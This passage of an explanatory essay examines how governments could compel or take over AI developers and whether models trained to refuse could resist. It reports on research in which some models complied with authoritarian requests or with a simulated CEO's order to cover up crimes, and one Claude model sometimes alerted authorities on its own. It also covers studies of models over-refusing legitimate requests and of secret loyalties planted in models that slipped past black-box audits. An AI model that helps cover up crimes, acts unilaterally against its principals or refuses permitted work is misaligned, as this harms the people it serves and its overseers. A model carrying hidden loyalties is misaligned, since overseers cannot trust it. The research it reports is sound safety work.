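The ruling did not cancel the notice. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that Advanced Data Protection is still unavailable in Britain and that a final hearing is expected in 2027. By then Apple will have waited about two years for a decision on whether the government may make such demands. A smaller company without political allies in Washington or leaks to the press might have fought the whole case in secret.

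An AI chat service seems likely to count as a telecommunications service under the Act's broad definitions. If it does, a technical capability notice could give the authorities access to what people ask a model, but it would be hard to use one to obtain the model itself, because the obligations have to serve surveillance warrants. The Act's *national security notice* is more worrying for a developer because it can require a telecommunications operator in the UK to provide "services or facilities" that help an intelligence service work more securely or more effectively. A capable AI model would fit that description well. A judicial commissioner would still have to find the notice necessary and proportionate.

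### British powers over sales and steelworks

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or undo a deal that gives someone control over a sensitive company or asset. Buyers must notify the government of most large acquisitions of shares in AI companies. Assets include software, algorithms and trade secrets, so ministers could also stop a developer from licensing its weights to a foreign customer. In November 2022 they ordered the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia to sell 86 per cent of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh factory it had bought the year before. The state paid Nexperia nothing, but the company kept the proceeds of the sale. Companies can ask a court to review such an order. The government's powers depend on a change of control, so the Act is of little use against a developer that is not selling anything.

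Parliament can fill a gap like this quickly. On Saturday 12 April 2025, it passed a law in one day that let ministers give orders to steelmakers, because ministers feared that British Steel's Chinese owner would let its blast furnaces go cold. Truman lost his steel case because Congress had not authorised the seizure. British courts could not have struck down the 2025 law, because they have no power to overturn an Act of Parliament.

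British law also allows the government to nationalise a company without paying its owners much. When the government nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, Parliament told the valuer to assume that the bank had no state support. On that assumption the shares were worth nothing, and in 2012 the European Court of Human Rights rejected the shareholders' complaint. Shares in an AI developer that was losing money could also be valued at nothing if the law required the valuer to assume that investors would put in no more money.

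### Property and business rights in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights protects property in Britain and most other European countries. Inside the EU, companies can also rely on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects property and the freedom to conduct a business whenever EU law applies. Neither document guarantees owners the full market price for property the state takes. In 1986 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's nationalisation of its shipbuilders and aircraft makers, although the owners said they had received only a fraction of what the companies were worth.

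Owners have a weaker claim to compensation when the state restricts how they use their property than when it takes the property. Estonia refused to let the telecoms company Elisa use equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. In March 2026 an advocate general, a legal adviser to the EU's top court, treated the ban as a limit on the use of property, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026). Elisa would therefore get compensation only if the burden was disproportionately heavy. She also said that a ban needs a specific assessment of the equipment and the risk, and that courts must be able to review the ban. Her opinion does not bind the judges. Jones Day's *EU Court To Clarify EU Boundaries On National Security Measures* (2026) expected their judgment before the end of the year.

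Courts do sometimes award compensation. In June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered Denmark to pay the network operator TDC NET about $12 million for forcing it to remove Huawei equipment (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). The court held that the removal order went beyond regulation. An AI developer told to stop serving some customers would probably be in Elisa's position. If officials took a copy of its weights, it would have a better argument that it had lost property outright.

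### Whether Anthropic's dispute could happen in Europe

In *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web), Constantin (2026) argues that the dispute could not happen in the same way in Europe. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a developer that refused a military use would depend on its contract, with "no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to".

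Constantin is right that a developer that objected to mass surveillance by an intelligence service could not rely on the AI Act's bans, because they do not apply to such surveillance. But the American designation came from procurement law rather than an AI law, and European procurement law has a rough equivalent. A 2009 directive lets a defence ministry exclude a bidder that it considers not reliable enough to rule out risks to national security, and the ministry may rely on secret evidence.

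European states do exclude companies in this way. Lithuania removed two companies from public tenders in 2024 after its security authorities found links to foreign state bodies, and both went to court. An advocate general at the EU's Court of Justice gave an opinion on the Lithuanian law on 8 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions*, the advocate general advised that an exclusion must have a set duration and be based on up-to-date evidence of a real and serious threat relevant to the particular contract. The company must also be able to answer the case against it, and a judge must independently examine any classified material. If the court agrees, a European developer would have better procedural protection than the D.C. Circuit gave Anthropic.

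That protection may fail in practice. Maculevičienė, in *The Balance Between National Security and EU Public Procurement Law*, warns of an "accountability gap" when a security agency assesses the threat and another body awards the contract, because each can leave the company's objections to the other. Companies in Europe also risk winning their cases too late. Germany has stopped most unsuccessful bidders from holding up a contract while they appeal, first for military purchases in February 2026 and then for all public procurement in July. The law firm Noerr, in *I‑Sete Judgment* (2026), thinks this may conflict with a September ruling on a similar Portuguese rule, in which the EU court required judges to hear the bidder and weigh the interests at stake.

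The article's claim is therefore too strong, though Europe has had no dispute quite like Anthropic's. The exclusions so far concern Chinese equipment and companies with suspected ties to hostile states, not a domestic supplier that insists on its terms. A European developer might also find it hard to prove that officials were punishing its speech, but it might not have to, because a court applying the proportionality test asks whether the exclusion went further than necessary, whatever the motive. A proposed EU cybersecurity law would also let the European Commission designate "high-risk suppliers" and exclude them from critical technology.

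### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

EU member states keep their own emergency powers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law, written to secure supplies of essential goods, against Nexperia, which makes simple chips that carmakers need in large numbers and is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. He feared that Nexperia's knowledge and factories would leave Europe. The order let him block or reverse the company's decisions, but he did not take its shares. The public learned of the order only in mid-October.

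The Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that hears company disputes, went further than the minister. At the request of Nexperia's own managers, it suspended the Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and placed Wingtech's shares with an administrator. Wingtech remained the owner but could no longer vote. The allegations against Zhang included placing large orders with another company he owned, according to IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026).

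China responded in October by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. The plant had handled about 70 per cent of the company's shipments, the head of its Chinese business told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). Honda had to stop making some cars. Beijing lifted the ban after Trump met Xi Jinping, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control of Nexperia, as a "show of goodwill" (The Independent, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*). In December Beijing was still asking the Dutch government to withdraw the order entirely (China Daily, *China urges Dutch government to cancel administrative order against Nexperia*).

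The minister's intervention lasted about seven weeks, but the court's measures are still in force more than a year later. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into possible mismanagement. On 11 November it told Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in Chinese courts or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to the state-run Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials are looking for investors who might buy a minority or even a majority stake.

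Wingtech has so far got very little back. Its shares lost more than 70 per cent of their value in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Much of this happened under ordinary company law, so a government with the support of an AI developer's senior managers might not need an emergency statute to separate the company from its owners, at least in a country whose courts have powers like the Enterprise Chamber's.

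### China's duty to assist

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. Officials can detain people for up to 15 days for obstructing this work. Intelligence agencies may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, but must return them and compensate the owners for any damage. Chinese officials say foreigners exaggerate the law, since it also requires the agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. But a company that thought a request was unlawful could not challenge it in an independent court, because Chinese judges answer to the Communist Party.

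The Chinese state also has less visible ways to influence a company. Company law requires firms to accommodate a Communist Party organisation, which any workplace with at least three party members is supposed to have. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and with it the right to appoint one of three directors. Since 2023 China has also required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The government therefore already decides some of what Chinese models are trained not to say, while lawyers in the United States still disagree about whether their government could order any retraining.

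China's treatment of the ride-hailing company Didi shows how a government can punish a company for ignoring an official request. Regulators reportedly urged Didi to delay its sale of shares in New York, but it went ahead on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later they announced a security review, and within the week they had ordered its app out of Chinese app stores, where it stayed for about 18 months. Didi left the New York exchange in 2022, when its shares were worth less than a fifth of their original price, and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. The regulators also had real concerns about how Didi handled personal data. No AI developer could run its business for long under such treatment, and its rivals would take its customers.

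### Ownership under pressure in Russia

Pavel Durov founded VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network. By his account, the security service told him in December 2013 to hand over data on the organisers of protests in Ukraine, and he refused. He sold his 12 per cent stake the next month, lost his job as chief executive in April 2014, and left Russia. That autumn a company controlled by Alisher Usmanov, a billionaire on good terms with the Kremlin, completed its purchase of the network, so the state could rely on the owner to obey without nationalising the company.

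The search company Yandex had a Dutch parent and a New York listing, but neither protected its Russian business after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia required foreign owners to sell for no more than half the market value. In 2024 the Dutch parent sold the business to a group of Russian investors for about $5 billion in cash and shares, though the whole company had been worth around $30 billion in late 2021. The parent kept the operations outside Russia, including a data centre in Finland and more than a thousand employees. It renamed itself Nebius and now rents out computers for AI.

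Russian owners could once take claims to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2014 the court awarded almost €1.9 billion to the shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the state had broken up. Russia did not pay, and in 2022 it left the European Convention on Human Rights, which the court enforces.

| | What the state can compel | Secrecy | Who reviews the order | What the owner gets back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
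| United Kingdom | Access to communications; services for intelligence agencies; the sale of a business | Strong for notices, but Apple weakened it in court | A judicial commissioner, then a tribunal or court | Part of the compliance costs; the price in a forced sale; possibly nothing after nationalisation |
| EU countries | Varies by country; the Dutch minister could block company decisions | Usually short, though evidence may stay classified | National courts, with guidance from the EU court | Compensation for property taken; rarely anything for restrictions |
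| China | Help with intelligence work; changes to a model's answers | Strong | Courts that answer to the party | Payment for requisitioned property; nothing for lost business |
| Russia | User data; in practice, the sale of the company | Often informal, with no written order | Courts that seldom oppose the Kremlin | Whatever price the state permits |

### Moving to another country

An American developer that feared capture and wanted to move to London, Paris or Abu Dhabi would need to take its weights, its researchers and enough chips to train the next model. The US government could block the transfer of the weights with the export controls it used against Anthropic in June 2026. It restricted Anthropic's models within hours, while moving a frontier developer would take years.

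The American government can cut off a developer's chip supply even after the developer leaves the United States, because Nvidia designs most of the best chips and American export rules cover chips made abroad with American technology. The French developer Mistral shows that a company can build good models outside the United States, but it too relies on Nvidia. Constantin writes that Indian developers who had built on Anthropic's two restricted models lost access to them overnight, although India's own government had done nothing.

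Other states can also assert authority over a company after it moves abroad. The AI company Manus began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Within weeks, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with its technology export rules. Staff with relatives or property in the country the company left also remain exposed to pressure there.

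The most encouraging example is Telegram, the messaging service Durov built after he lost VKontakte. Its servers were outside Russia, and when it refused to give the security service its encryption keys, Russia spent two years trying to block it and gave up in 2020. But Durov later faced demands from another state. In August 2024 French police arrested him near Paris in an investigation of crimes committed through Telegram and its alleged failure to cooperate with the authorities. The next month Telegram said it would give the phone numbers and internet addresses of suspected criminals to authorities that made valid legal requests. The French case may well be justified, and it was certainly not an attempt to take the company.

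Which country a developer moves to therefore matters more than how far it moves. Britain and the EU countries have independent judges, but their governments also want powerful AI and have laws that could compel a developer to give some help. A Gulf monarchy might promise cheap electricity and friendly treatment, but its ruler could break those promises without being held to them in court. Il Foglio reports that Italy's Five Star Movement has put "state-run artificial intelligence" in its programme, so a developer that moved to Italy might meet the same demand under a later government.

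### Spreading weights and computers

A developer could instead stay where it is and keep copies of its model in several countries. This makes it less likely to lose the model but makes it easier for some government to obtain a copy. Suppose that five countries each hold a complete copy, and that each has an independent 20 per cent chance of seizing it. The chance that at least one government gets the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The chance that the developer loses every copy is 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent.

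A better method, which cryptographers call secret sharing, can split the key to an encrypted model into five pieces, so that any three can recover the key but any two reveal nothing about it.

| Storage | Chance that a government gets a usable copy | Chance that the company cannot use its own |
|---|---|---|
| One copy in one country | 20% | 20% |
| A complete copy in each of five countries | 67% | 0.03% |
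| Encrypted copies in all five, with the key in five pieces | 6% if governments pool the pieces they seize, otherwise none | 6% |

These odds apply only to a model in storage. To run it, the company has to unlock the weights, and a government that controls the data centre may then be able to copy them. Special chips can keep weights encrypted while they are in use, but the chips may not withstand an intelligence service with unlimited time and physical access. The home government could also order the managers to collect the pieces. To guard against that, the people holding the pieces would have to live in different countries and be free to refuse.

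An AI developer that spreads its computers across several countries gives each host state something to bargain with. Nexperia's headquarters could stop sending silicon wafers to the Dongguan plant, and China could stop the finished chips from leaving, so each side could damage the company but neither could run all of it. In September 2026 a Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and another Dutch company, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). An AI developer with half its computers in the Gulf would be harder for Washington to take over completely, but it would have to satisfy two governments.

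A foreign government can be a useful ally when it has its own reasons to resist the capture. The US government got American users excluded from the British demand on Apple, and China's export ban helped end the Dutch minister's control of Nexperia. But British users still lack Advanced Data Protection, and Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, still does not control the company. A foreign shareholder may also be able to bring an arbitration claim under an investment treaty, which a domestic owner usually cannot, but such claims take years and the usual remedy is financial compensation.

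## Company rules and AI models that refuse

Anthropic's leaders chose to refuse the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. A later chief executive could choose differently, as Google's managers did when they went back to military work. AI developers have tried to create safeguards that would outlast their present executives by changing who elects the board, publishing safety policies, and training models to decline certain requests no matter who makes them.

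### Who can replace Anthropic's managers

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This gives the directors some legal protection if they turn down a profitable contract. But only shareholders can sue to enforce the purpose, and those suing a listed Delaware company may need to own as much as $2 million of its stock between them. A director who wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms could also argue that defending the country benefits humanity.

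The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more influence. Its five trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose new trustees themselves after consulting it. By the time the company listed its shares in November 2026, the trustees could elect four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), which is enough to dismiss a chief executive.

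Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, so they can still outvote everyone else in most shareholder votes. An older forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the concern that stockholders could overrule or abolish the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Outside investors could not overrule it against the founders' wishes.

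The founders' control can end. If the group that holds the share has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Trust would then largely run the company. Zvi thinks the Trust's members look well suited to ordinary corporate governance but not to judging the dangers of AI.

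Company rules don't bind a government, and an export control letter has the same legal force whoever sits on the board. The founders' voting share does block one route to capture, since an administration that bought every share on public sale would still have fewer votes than they do. But officials could try to persuade seven founders or five trustees, and people who are independent of investors may still have ties to the state. Chris Liddell, whom Anthropic lists as a director, was a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. His experience could help the company negotiate with the administration, or it could make the board more willing to give in.

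### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised. The company that makes ChatGPT became a public benefit corporation, and a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints its whole board and can remove directors at any time. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, but its control comes from its right to appoint the board. At first nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 also suggests that a board cannot easily use its legal powers against a chief executive whose staff would leave with him.

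The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, allowed the reorganisation after OpenAI made several promises, including that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not its profits, in decisions about safety and security. Two state governments can therefore demand explanations from OpenAI. They might use this power to support the company against a federal takeover or to pursue their own aims.

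### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The money makes it much better able to survive a dispute. At the end of September, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and owed $69.8 billion within a year for computing and other purchases. It could have kept paying bills at that rate for almost two years without any revenue. The company itself received about $79.4 billion from the sale, which extends this to about three years. These estimates leave out salaries, and the bills will probably grow because most of the company's commitments fall due later. Even so, Anthropic could now absorb the several billion dollars that it expected Hegseth's boycott to cost in 2026.

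A long stoppage would still be very expensive. Zvi's article quotes a report that Anthropic must pay $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage". It would owe this money even if a government order had driven its customers away. A Common Dreams article predicts that once pension funds own the shares, millions of investors will also oppose any slowdown. If the share price falls each time an official attacks the company, investors may press for a settlement, and although they cannot outvote the founders, they can sell their shares.

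On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But as Zvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its progress only if the rest of the industry does the same. The prospectus is the better guide to what Anthropic expects to do, because investors can sue over false statements in it, while courts often treat a chief executive's broad declarations of principle as too vague to sue over.

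### The pledge to pause

Anthropic had already withdrawn a more definite promise, first published in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The company now publishes safety goals and risk reports, but it no longer promises to pause training if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

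Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. If one careful developer pauses for a year and three others do not, equally dangerous models will probably still appear, and the careful developer will have less influence over how people use them. Anthropic had also hoped its example would lead to similar rules across the industry and in law, but this has mostly not happened.

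The policy's critics argue that the pledge was supposed to matter most in a close race, when a company is most tempted to take risks. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told Time that the change was a sign that methods of assessing danger were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that the danger could now grow gradually, with no fixed point at which anyone had to raise the alarm. A pause by one company might achieve little, but a company has not really limited itself if it keeps its promises only when its competitors' actions allow it to.

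The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. Anthropic gave up the pledge to pause but kept its two limits on military use, so the change is weak evidence that it yields to officials. The change does weaken any future claim by Anthropic that its policy forbids what an official wants. The official can answer that the board may change the policy, as it did in February, when the trustees did not prevent it.

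OpenAI has revised its rules too. In January 2024 it removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy. Since April 2025, its safety framework has allowed it to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A developer could make a promise harder to withdraw by giving someone else the right to enforce it, for example through a clause in its charter that only independent trustees can waive. A new chief executive could not then withdraw the promise alone, but Congress could still override it by passing a law.

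### Training the model itself to refuse

A model trained to refuse might decline an order even after its developer's managers had given in to a government. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes the passage in which Anthropic says it wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Anthropic wants to preserve the check that soldiers and officials provide when they refuse to take part in a coup.

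Anthropic asks Claude to judge legitimacy by considering whether someone is gaining power through a fair process or through fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly. But Anthropic does not want Claude to lie, sabotage its work or resist retraining, however bad the order. If thieves took Claude's weights, Claude should stop helping them and become passive. This restraint makes Claude less useful as a check on a government that has seized it. Anthropic still has a good reason for the restraint, because nobody can yet confirm that a model's judgement is sound, and a model that fought its overseers over a mistaken belief could do great harm.

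OpenAI gives its models less discretion. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the models should behave, rules out their use for persecution or mass surveillance. But according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be judging morality on a very broad scale. OpenAI's principles for national security work leave the limits on government use of AI to accountable democratic institutions. This gives the company a more modest role, but it offers little protection if the government is attacking those institutions.

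A third proposal would have models follow the law instead of judging legitimacy. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) consider AI agents that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts. They want developers to design these agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the person giving the instructions. In a shorter article for Lawfare, they propose that agents doing high-stakes government work should have to obey a core set of constitutional and criminal prohibitions. They call an agent without such limits an "AI henchman". Fear of prison may deter a human official from breaking the law, but an AI agent has no such fear, so its restraint has to come from its training.

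Law has practical advantages over morality as a standard for AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* points out that law comes from a small set of authoritative texts, is usually more precise, and has established ways of settling disputes. A legal standard would also fit the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause, because a law-following model would let the military do everything the clause permits.

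A model that refused only illegal orders would not have satisfied Amodei, who objected to kinds of surveillance that may be legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the similar problem that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale, and existing law was not written with this in mind. The model would also need to know whose reading of the law to follow. If it had deferred to the Justice Department, it would have helped carry out Trump's orders against law firms, which four trial judges struck down. If it waited for the courts, it would delay many lawful orders for months.

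### What models do when someone asks

Some models refuse openly authoritarian requests. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 per cent. Resistance was generally lower in the harder parts of the test, where models often failed to identify what they were contributing to. AI models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the grades against human judgements. He warns that testing public models cannot show what an official or executive with special access could make a model do.

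*I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports a simpler experiment, in which a simulated chief executive told AI agents to help cover up crimes. Each model faced the scenario ten times. Both Claude models refused every time, Grok 4 refused half the time, DeepSeek V3.2 refused once, and Amazon's Nova 2 and the Chinese model GLM 4.7 never refused. One Claude model sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities, which would alarm a government customer much more than a refusal.

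Models refuse much less often when a request to gain power is not obviously wrong. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from another party. They refused 13.8 per cent when that party was an individual and 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. Refusals of other sensitive requests did not rise in this way, so the models seem to respond to how many people would lose power.

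These low rates are not necessarily a failure, because none of the PowerBench requests involved illegal means, and a model that refused to help anyone compete for a promotion would be useless. But the average refusal rate for power-related requests ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 per cent across models, so a government could choose one that rarely refuses. The rates may also be lower in normal use, because the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and turning it on reduced refusals in a preliminary check of eight models.

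Foreign influence campaigns are a clearer case of misuse. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) drew on more than 2,100 real operations linked to authoritarian states to test 17 models from eight providers. Most of the models helped at least some of the time.

Obedience appears to depend more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is. In *The Pushback Paradox* (2026), about 58 per cent of the tested models followed the user's instructions completely and about 17 per cent did not follow them at all. Models of similar size and ability behaved differently, and one model's behaviour changed with a single new release. Claude's refusals therefore protect the public only if the more obedient models are much less capable, or if their developers also train them to refuse.

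### When a refusal is wrong

Refusals can also help a government suppress its opponents. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on political requests that differed only in the country concerned. Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the request was about China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the purpose was to support the government peacefully. This matches earlier findings on Chinese censorship, though the experiment cannot establish that regulation caused the refusals.

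Models sold elsewhere have a similar bias. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that ten commercial models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive leaders and governments as they were to refuse to criticise others. A faction that captured a developer might want to strengthen this tendency so that the model would not help anyone organise a protest.

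In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 per cent of these requests. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* compares this result with Hall's. Together, the results show that some models will carry out authoritarian instructions but will not help people evade them, which makes these models poor judges of legitimacy.

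A model can also refuse a lawful government too often. Suppose an agency sends a model a million requests a year, of which 100 are part of an illegal seizure of power. The model refuses 95 per cent of those 100 and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the rest. It will refuse 95 bad requests and about 10,000 good ones, so fewer than one refusal in 100 will be justified, and officials will learn to treat refusals as faults. If the model wrongly refused only one good request in 100,000, about nine refusals in ten would be justified. A developer could probably achieve this only by training the model to refuse in flagrant cases and comply in doubtful ones.

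Many cases are not flagrant. Hall notes that a request to improve a system for scoring citizens' engagement could serve ordinary administration or repression, depending on facts the model cannot access. He also sets out an objection, shared by Hegseth, that companies should not overrule an elected government. Another Lawfare article questions the source of Anthropic's authority to issue a constitution. Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* objects that Claude has the discretion of a professional but not the accountability, since it has no licence to lose and nobody faces consequences for its mistakes.

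The best reply is that a refusing model, like a refusing company, only withholds its own work. Wrongly refusing a lawful order causes a delay while an official asks a person to do the job, whereas obeying an order that is part of a coup could prevent the country's next election. But this reply depends on having people who can still do the work. An army that had replaced its crews with AI could not quickly call them back. A wrongful refusal could therefore leave it defenceless, though a justified refusal would also matter most in such an army.

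### Retraining, audits and records

Whoever holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Zvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that Anthropic has not stated who must approve changes to the constitution, so a captured management could rewrite it before retraining the model. The document also gives outsiders no right to object. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes it as a tool for training the model, not a source of legal liability.

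A government might get a more obedient version of Claude without seizing anything. The constitution covers general-access Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that some specialised models do not fully fit it. None of the experiments described above tested a version built for a government, so their refusal rates may not apply to the models that matter most.

Some of the staff needed to retrain a model might refuse or tell someone. Independent auditors could also make retraining harder to hide by running the same tests on the government and public versions, both before the government version goes into use and after every change. The auditors would need access to the training data as well as the finished model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that outside testing mostly missed loyalties that researchers had planted in models, while checks of the training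 data were much more reliable.

Auditors would also need to know who instructs the model after its release. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) found that authoritarian standing instructions made 15 of 17 models promote more authoritarian views. An agency could require two named officials to approve any change to a model's standing instructions, and keep a record that neither could alter. The record would not stop an unlawful order, but it would give a judge evidence of who gave it, which might make officials more careful.

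Someone outside the chain of command has to be able to read the record. Inspectors general investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies and are the obvious choice, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. A president would find it harder to suppress a second copy held by a court or a congressional committee, sealed if necessary.
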